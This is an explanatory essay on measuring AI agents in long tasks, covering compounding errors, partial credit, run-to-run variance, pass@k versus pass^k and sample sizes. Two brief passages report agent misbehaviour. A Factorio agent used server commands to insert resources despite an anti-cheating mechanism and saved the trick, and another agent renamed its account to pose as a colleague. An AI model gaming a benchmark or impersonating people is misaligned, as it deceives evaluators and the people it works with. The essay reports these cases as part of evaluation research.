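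The share of chains in which agents fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Jin and colleagues consider this measure less informative because one miss fails the whole chain, but it allows a rough calculation of the horizon residual. Each bug that started from official code was tested separately, so the 20.0% is in effect the product rule's prediction, correctly calculated within each chain. The residual is ln(20.0 / 17.0), only about 0.16.

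The success rate can fall a lot per bug but only a little per chain, because once a chain has failed, later failures don't change its result. Across the three versions of the harness, agents that inherited their own code fixed the third bug in 22% of chains and completed 17% of chains perfectly. These and the other published averages imply that they fixed the third bug at least 40% of the time after two successes, but only 5% to 12% of the time after an earlier failure. Some of that difference exists because certain chains are harder throughout, but most of the damage seems to come from building on a fix that had already failed. Agents whose work was correct so far did nearly as well as agents with the official code.

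ChainSWE's strongest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may inherit less damage because they make fewer mistakes to begin with.

Mistakes in the visible history can also make a model perform worse, even though the conversation made little difference here. Peng and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which varied how many of a model's earlier answers were wrong while keeping the format and number of turns the same. The model did better when its history contained fewer mistakes. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect in real work is unknown.

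### What goes wrong in long runs

Wang, Bai and colleagues studied which kinds of mistake cause long tasks to fail. They lengthened tasks by adding steps that the agent couldn't skip or by joining separate tasks. Two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, attempted tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot arm. In all four areas, success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length. That length was much shorter for websites than for operating systems or databases.

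An AI judge then sorted the failed runs into seven types. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. A planning failure might be doing things in the wrong order, such as deleting a backup before the data has been copied. Memory failures include losing information that no longer fits in the context and ignoring an instruction that is still in the context.

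The published figures support the claim about planning better than the claim about length. Planning errors made up 95% of failures with the robot arm, 79% with databases, 75% on websites and 37% in operating systems. Lost information accounted for 18.3% of the GPT model's failures but 2.2% of Claude's, so it isn't a general feature of long tasks. The charts divide failures by area and model but not by task length, so they can't show whether the mix of errors changed as tasks got longer or the same mistakes became more common.

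In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, and trace each failure to its origin. The typical mistake came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but agents seldom acted on it.

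In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the plan itself was wrong, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake. This also limits what backtracking can do in Factorio. But the study includes only failed runs, and successful runs may contain just as many early mistakes that the agents noticed and corrected.

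### The missing experiment in games and 3D tools

There appears to be no published experiment like ChainSWE in Factorio, Minecraft or Blender. The closest results each lack something.

In the Task Mirage study, a GPT model planned tasks for a simulated robot arm in a 3D environment. As the tasks grew over four levels, its success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4%. If each level had added one more task as easy as the first, compounding alone would have lowered success only to about 74% (0.926^4) by the fourth level. The model had to write its whole plan in advance and never saw what the arm did, so it could not correct mistakes. Harder later steps might also explain the fall, and this can't be ruled out because nobody tested those steps from a clean start.

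*MUSE* (2026), an agent that builds and edits 3D scenes, built a scene and then edited it twice in each of 50 test chains. It completed 89 of the 100 edits, and both edits in 39 of the 50 chains (78%). If each edit had an independent 89% chance of success, both would succeed in about 79% of chains. No chain had two failed edits, whereas in ChainSWE one failure usually led to another. The difference may be because an agent can usually move a chair even if it failed to replace a lamp.

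But every edit in the *MUSE* test started from the agent's own earlier scene, so the 89% already includes any harm from building on earlier work. The close match therefore can't show that there was no such harm.

*EditHero* (2026) would allow a proper test because it covers successive edits to 3D objects and includes a complete correct version of the object after each edit. A tester could have the agent make each edit twice, starting once from the correct version and once from its own. In Factorio, a tester could use saved games to make the same comparison, starting the agent once from an expert's half-built factory and once from its own.

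### Credit for part of a task

If nearly every agent fails a long task, a pass-or-fail score gives little information about any of them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much partial credit changes scores. On 30 tasks where agents had to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program, the average pass-or-fail score was 0.221 out of 1. Giving credit for six stages of progress raised the average on the same tasks to 0.653.

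Partial credit distinguishes an agent that never got started from one that nearly finished. But the score depends on how many points each stage earns, and most of the difficulty may be in the last stage, so a score of 0.653 doesn't mean the agents did 65% of the useful work. A program that handles the published examples but gives wrong results on new data may be useless.

Li, Li and colleagues also score each run every 30 minutes for up to three hours, which can reveal when an agent overwrites correct work. The time of scoring affects comparisons between models too. On the tasks carried over from the first version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.53 after an hour, but Astra finished at 0.56 and Sol at 0.58.

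Factorio's milestones also give partial credit, but they record only that the agent once made something. The reset in the *Prime Agent* run showed up in the number of technologies currently available, but a count of technologies ever reached would have stayed at five. In another run that *Prime Agent* describes, the agent found server commands that put resources directly into its assembling machines. It used them despite a mechanism meant to discourage cheating, and saved the method for later. Goods made this way could count as progress.

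In BlenderWorld, GPT-6 Astra earned at least 90% of the rubric's weight on 143 of the 223 tasks but 100% on only 94. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 85 and 57. Astra therefore came close on 49 tasks without meeting every requirement, but the missed requirements could range from the colour of a wall to a properly modelled person.

Whether a task reaches the 90% line also depends on how many criteria its rubric has. If all criteria have equal weight, missing one of 12 gives a score of 92%, while missing one of eight gives 88%. Astra missed a single criterion on 64 tasks, but only 49 of its tasks scored between 90% and 100%, so at least 15 of the 64 scored below 90%.

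Partial credit can also count one mistake several times. If the balls in an animation never move, the agent may lose separate marks for the missing paths, collisions and paint trails, even though one fix might restore them all. The same thing happens when the first machine in a supply chain fails. For tasks whose steps depend heavily on earlier ones, testers could also report how far each agent got before its first failure and how often it recovered.

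## How many runs does a reliable score need?

An agent can do well on a task in one run and badly in another. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A tester who saw only one run of each model could have concluded that either one was far better.

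### Where the variation comes from

A language model picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 runs in total. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the gap. The servers that run a model round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group requests, which is enough to change a token.

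Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. In Factorio, an early choice about where to put a furnace changes where every later belt can go.

Whether a run succeeds can depend on a single behavior. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues gave GPT-4o their duplicate-records task 30 times, and it succeeded 14 times. The agent tended to ask for page 0 of the records, which was off by one. It eventually tried a different page number in all 14 successes and in none of the 16 failures.

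The environment also makes scores vary. A new Factorio map may put iron next to coal or far away from it, so testers should give every agent the same set of maps. Timing can also change results. In *ContractBench* (2026), some tasks use data that expires or limit how often an agent can send requests. Across repeated runs, 86.6% of model–task pairs gave the same result every time, and most of the variation came from eight timing-sensitive tasks.

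In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) compared how much scores vary by chance with how much they vary because of changes a tester might make on purpose. They built 432 versions of an agent, varying its model, instructions, time limit and other settings, and ran each version repeatedly on four scientific tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same version.

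*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in reasoning tests to repeating a test, which is far less than the figure for agents. That range seems to include only shifts that affect a whole repeat at once. Luck on single questions would fall in the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained, so the true difference between agents and reasoning tests is probably much less than fiftyfold.

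### What a run costs

For the first Factorio experiments, Hopkins and colleagues list costs of $503 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in open-play, $402 for GPT-4o and $19 for GPT-4o mini. They don't say whether these figures cover one run or all eight. The $503 was probably for a single run, so eight would have cost about $4,000. Claude's output works out to about 650 tokens a step if the $503 covered one run of 5,000 steps, but only 81 if it covered eight, and its programs averaged 65 lines, which won't fit in 81 tokens.

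The Minecraft run cost about $520 at list prices and took 27 hours. Repeating BlenderWorld once for all 13 agents would mean building and judging another 2,899 projects.

Epoch AI's Earthborne Rangers test uses more repeat runs than most tests. Each model's score comes from five samples of ten playthroughs, which would take an experienced person 100 to 200 hours to play. Epoch AI used to take ten samples but halved the number to make room for other experiments. That change makes the uncertainty about 40% larger.

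### At least once, or every time

Two common measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Success rate on one attempt | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | under 0.1% |
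| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43.0% |

An agent that succeeds half the time therefore looks nearly perfect by pass@8 and nearly useless by pass^8. Pass@8 is appropriate if someone can check the results and keep the best one, and pass^8 if the agent has to do the same job eight times with nobody checking.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from the runs they have. With m runs of a task, of which c succeeded, the standard estimates are:

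pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, there are 45 pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in 15 pairs, so pass^2 is 33%. Both fail in 6, so at least one succeeds in the other 39, and pass@2 is 87%. Squaring the observed 60% success rate would give a pass^2 of 36%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

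As with the stages of a long task, the tester has to calculate each task's result before averaging. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus report an agent with an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent's successes are concentrated in certain tasks.

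GPT-6 Astra was unusually consistent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), where it attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It solved 42 tasks every time, failed six every time, and had mixed results on only two. Its pass@5 (tasks solved at least once) was therefore 88%, and its pass^5 (tasks solved every time) was 84%. One run per task would have been nearly enough for a reliable score.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) found much less consistency on planning and optimisation problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in Claude Code, solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three. It solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once but only one in all three.

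### What each benchmark reports

| Benchmark | What it reports | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Factorio lab-play, March 2025 | Average of four runs per task | How often does one attempt succeed? |
| Factorio open-play | Median of eight runs | How large a factory does a typical run build? |
| Factorio lab-play, version 0.3 | Pass@8 | Can the agent do this task at all? |
| Earthborne Rangers | Better of two scored games, over five samples | How well can it play after practice, with a second chance? |
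| BlenderWorld | One attempt per task | How good are first attempts across many commissions? |
| Minecraft | One completed run | Is it possible? |

These are all reasonable questions, but readers can easily confuse them. A pass@8 score doesn't show a factory owner how often an agent will succeed, because an agent that fails nine times out of ten still scores 57%.

Taking the better of two games has a milder version of this effect. An agent that scores 8 or 12 equally often averages 10, but the better of two games averages 11. By that measure, it would beat an agent that always scores 10.5.

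### What one success proves

The single Minecraft win is compatible with almost any success rate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%, because it excludes only rates that would give the agent less than a 2.5% chance of winning its one attempt.

If an agent succeeds in all n of its attempts, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0.025^(1/n). Five wins out of five would raise the lower end to 48%, at a cost of about $2,600, and 20 out of 20 would raise it to 83%. The calculation assumes the developers would have reported a failure as readily as a success.

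### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 94 of BlenderWorld's 223 tasks, or 42.2%. If these tasks are a fair sample of commissions of this kind, the standard error is:

√(0.422 × 0.578 / 223) = 0.033

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.5 points, in each direction, from roughly 36% to 49%. For Claude Opus 5's score of 25.6%, the interval extends about 5.7 points in each direction.

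Treating the two scores as independent gives a gap of 16.6 points with a standard error of 4.4. But both agents attempted the same tasks, and Fang and colleagues also report how their results overlap:

| | Opus 5 passed | Opus 5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra passed | 40 | 54 |
| Astra failed | 17 | 112 |

The agents differ on 71 tasks, which split 54 to 17. The other 152 don't favour either agent. The gap is still (54 − 17) / 223, or 16.6 points, but its standard error is now smaller:

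√(54 + 17 − 37² / 223) / 223 = 0.036

The paired comparison is more precise because some tasks are hard for every agent. If the sample happens to include many of these, both scores fall and the gap between them changes less. If the two agents' results were unrelated, both would have passed about 24 of the same tasks, but they both passed 40. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 50% more tasks.

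Astra's lead is therefore safe from this kind of error, but the order of the next two agents could change. GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement on 35 tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 26. That difference would be statistically significant only if Sol also passed at least 20 of the 26 tasks DeepSeek passed.

This analysis still doesn't measure run-to-run variation separately. Some of the 71 disagreements are presumably luck, where an agent failed a task it usually gets right. The standard error accounts for such luck if it is independent from task to task, but one attempt per task can't show how much there is or which tasks would have a different result next time. The calculation also omits anything that affects a whole run at once, such as an overloaded server. Fang and colleagues plan to repeat some runs to see whether the rankings hold.

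In *ORAgentBench*, the tasks DeepSeek solved varied a lot from run to run, but its overall scores were fairly steady, with a standard deviation of at most 6.5 points in any group of tasks. A second run of BlenderWorld could likewise give Astra about 42% again, even if it solved a noticeably different set of tasks.

With only a few tasks, a single result can change which agent set-up scores higher. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run on five coding tasks in which one set-up led another by an average of 0.054. Its lead on one task was 0.300, and without that task the other set-up would have been ahead by about 0.008. The tester then ran each set-up three more times and averaged the three scores for each task, which gave five paired results. Counting every repeat separately, as 15 pairs, would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

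### When one run is ten times better

Factorio's production score has no upper limit, so one exceptional run can dominate an average. These invented scores, in thousands, show the problem:

| Agent | Eight runs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65, 600 | 121 | 52.5 |
| B | 80, 85, 90, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 | 94 | 92.5 |

Agent A has the higher mean, but a randomly chosen run by B beats a randomly chosen run by A seven times out of eight. Without its last run, A's mean would be 52. The median gives a much better idea of what a single attempt will score, so Hopkins and colleagues were right to use it.

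The median also doesn't show that one run scored 600. That run may be the most interesting of the eight, because A may have found a strategy that it could learn to use every time. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published median of 293,206 doesn't show whether one of its factories produced a million.

Medians summarize results poorly when each run either succeeds or fails. In GPT-4o's 30 attempts at the duplicate-records task, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0 gives a median of 0. Two more successes would have raised it to 1. With only eight runs, publishing all eight scores would be simplest.

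### The average and the worst case

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also compared models by their worst results. In the harness that left every decision to the model, each model did 50 runs, ten on each of five tasks. A score of 1 means a perfect set of records.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |
| Average of the worst fifth of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
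| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |

GPT-5 has a slightly higher average and more excellent runs, but it failed completely at least once, on a task that mixes several kinds of fault. Haiku, a much smaller model, never scored below 0.787. Someone who can check the records and rerun a bad job might prefer GPT-5, while someone who sends the records straight to a customer would probably choose Haiku.

The worst run is a fragile statistic because it depends on a single result and can only get worse as testers add runs. Comparing two models' worst runs is therefore fair only if both models had the same number of runs. The average of the worst fifth is steadier because it uses ten runs, and Haiku does better on it too.

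### More runs or more tasks?

A tester with a fixed budget can try many tasks once or a few tasks many times. Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the variance of the average score:

variance = (τ² + q / N) / M

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs per task. The agent's true success rate on a task is p, and τ² is the variance of p across tasks. q is the average of p(1 − p), which measures chance variation between runs of the same task and is largest when the agent succeeds half the time. More runs per task reduce only q's contribution to the score's variance, while more tasks reduce the contributions of both q and τ².

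In their simulated example, true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes τ² 1/12 and q 1/6. A budget of 100 attempts then gives these standard errors:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 5.0 points |
| 50 tasks, two runs each | 5.8 points |
| 20 tasks, five runs each | 7.6 points |

Even unlimited runs on the 20 tasks would leave an error of 6.5 points, because those 20 might be unusually easy or hard. Testers who count repeated runs as new tasks underestimate the error. When Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 results as independent gave 2.5.

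Attempting 223 tasks once each, as BlenderWorld does, is therefore a good way to estimate average performance on commissions of this kind. But repeats are necessary to measure pass^k or to find out which tasks an agent does unreliably. They also matter for judging whether a change to an agent improved its results on a fixed set of tasks.

In the coding study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, an agent's overall score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so an apparent improvement of three points could easily be luck. A tester would need about nine full runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of two points.

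Running each task a few times measures an agent's overall performance fairly well but its performance on any single task poorly. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, compared each task's average score over five runs with its average over 30, using the same 40 tasks. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.918, but on six tasks they differed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

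More tasks or runs won't help much if the uncertainty comes from somewhere else. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks, using a reliability coefficient that is 1 if a ranking reflects only lasting differences and 0 if it reflects none. In the nine benchmarks with the most data, the coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a model in a particular harness), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves.

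Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the models' scores by at most 0.097, because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs cost over $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

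The data contain few repeated runs, so the analysis can't separate luck from other unexplained variation or show how much repeats would add. The benchmarks cover areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service, so the exact figures may not apply to factories or 3D scenes.

A game such as Minecraft offers one long task, so a tester must repeat it to learn how often an agent finishes it. The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference between agents the tester wants to detect. Distinguishing an agent that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 50% would take nearly 400 runs each, or about $200,000 per agent at the price of the Minecraft run. About a dozen runs each would be enough if the agents won 80% and 20% of the time.
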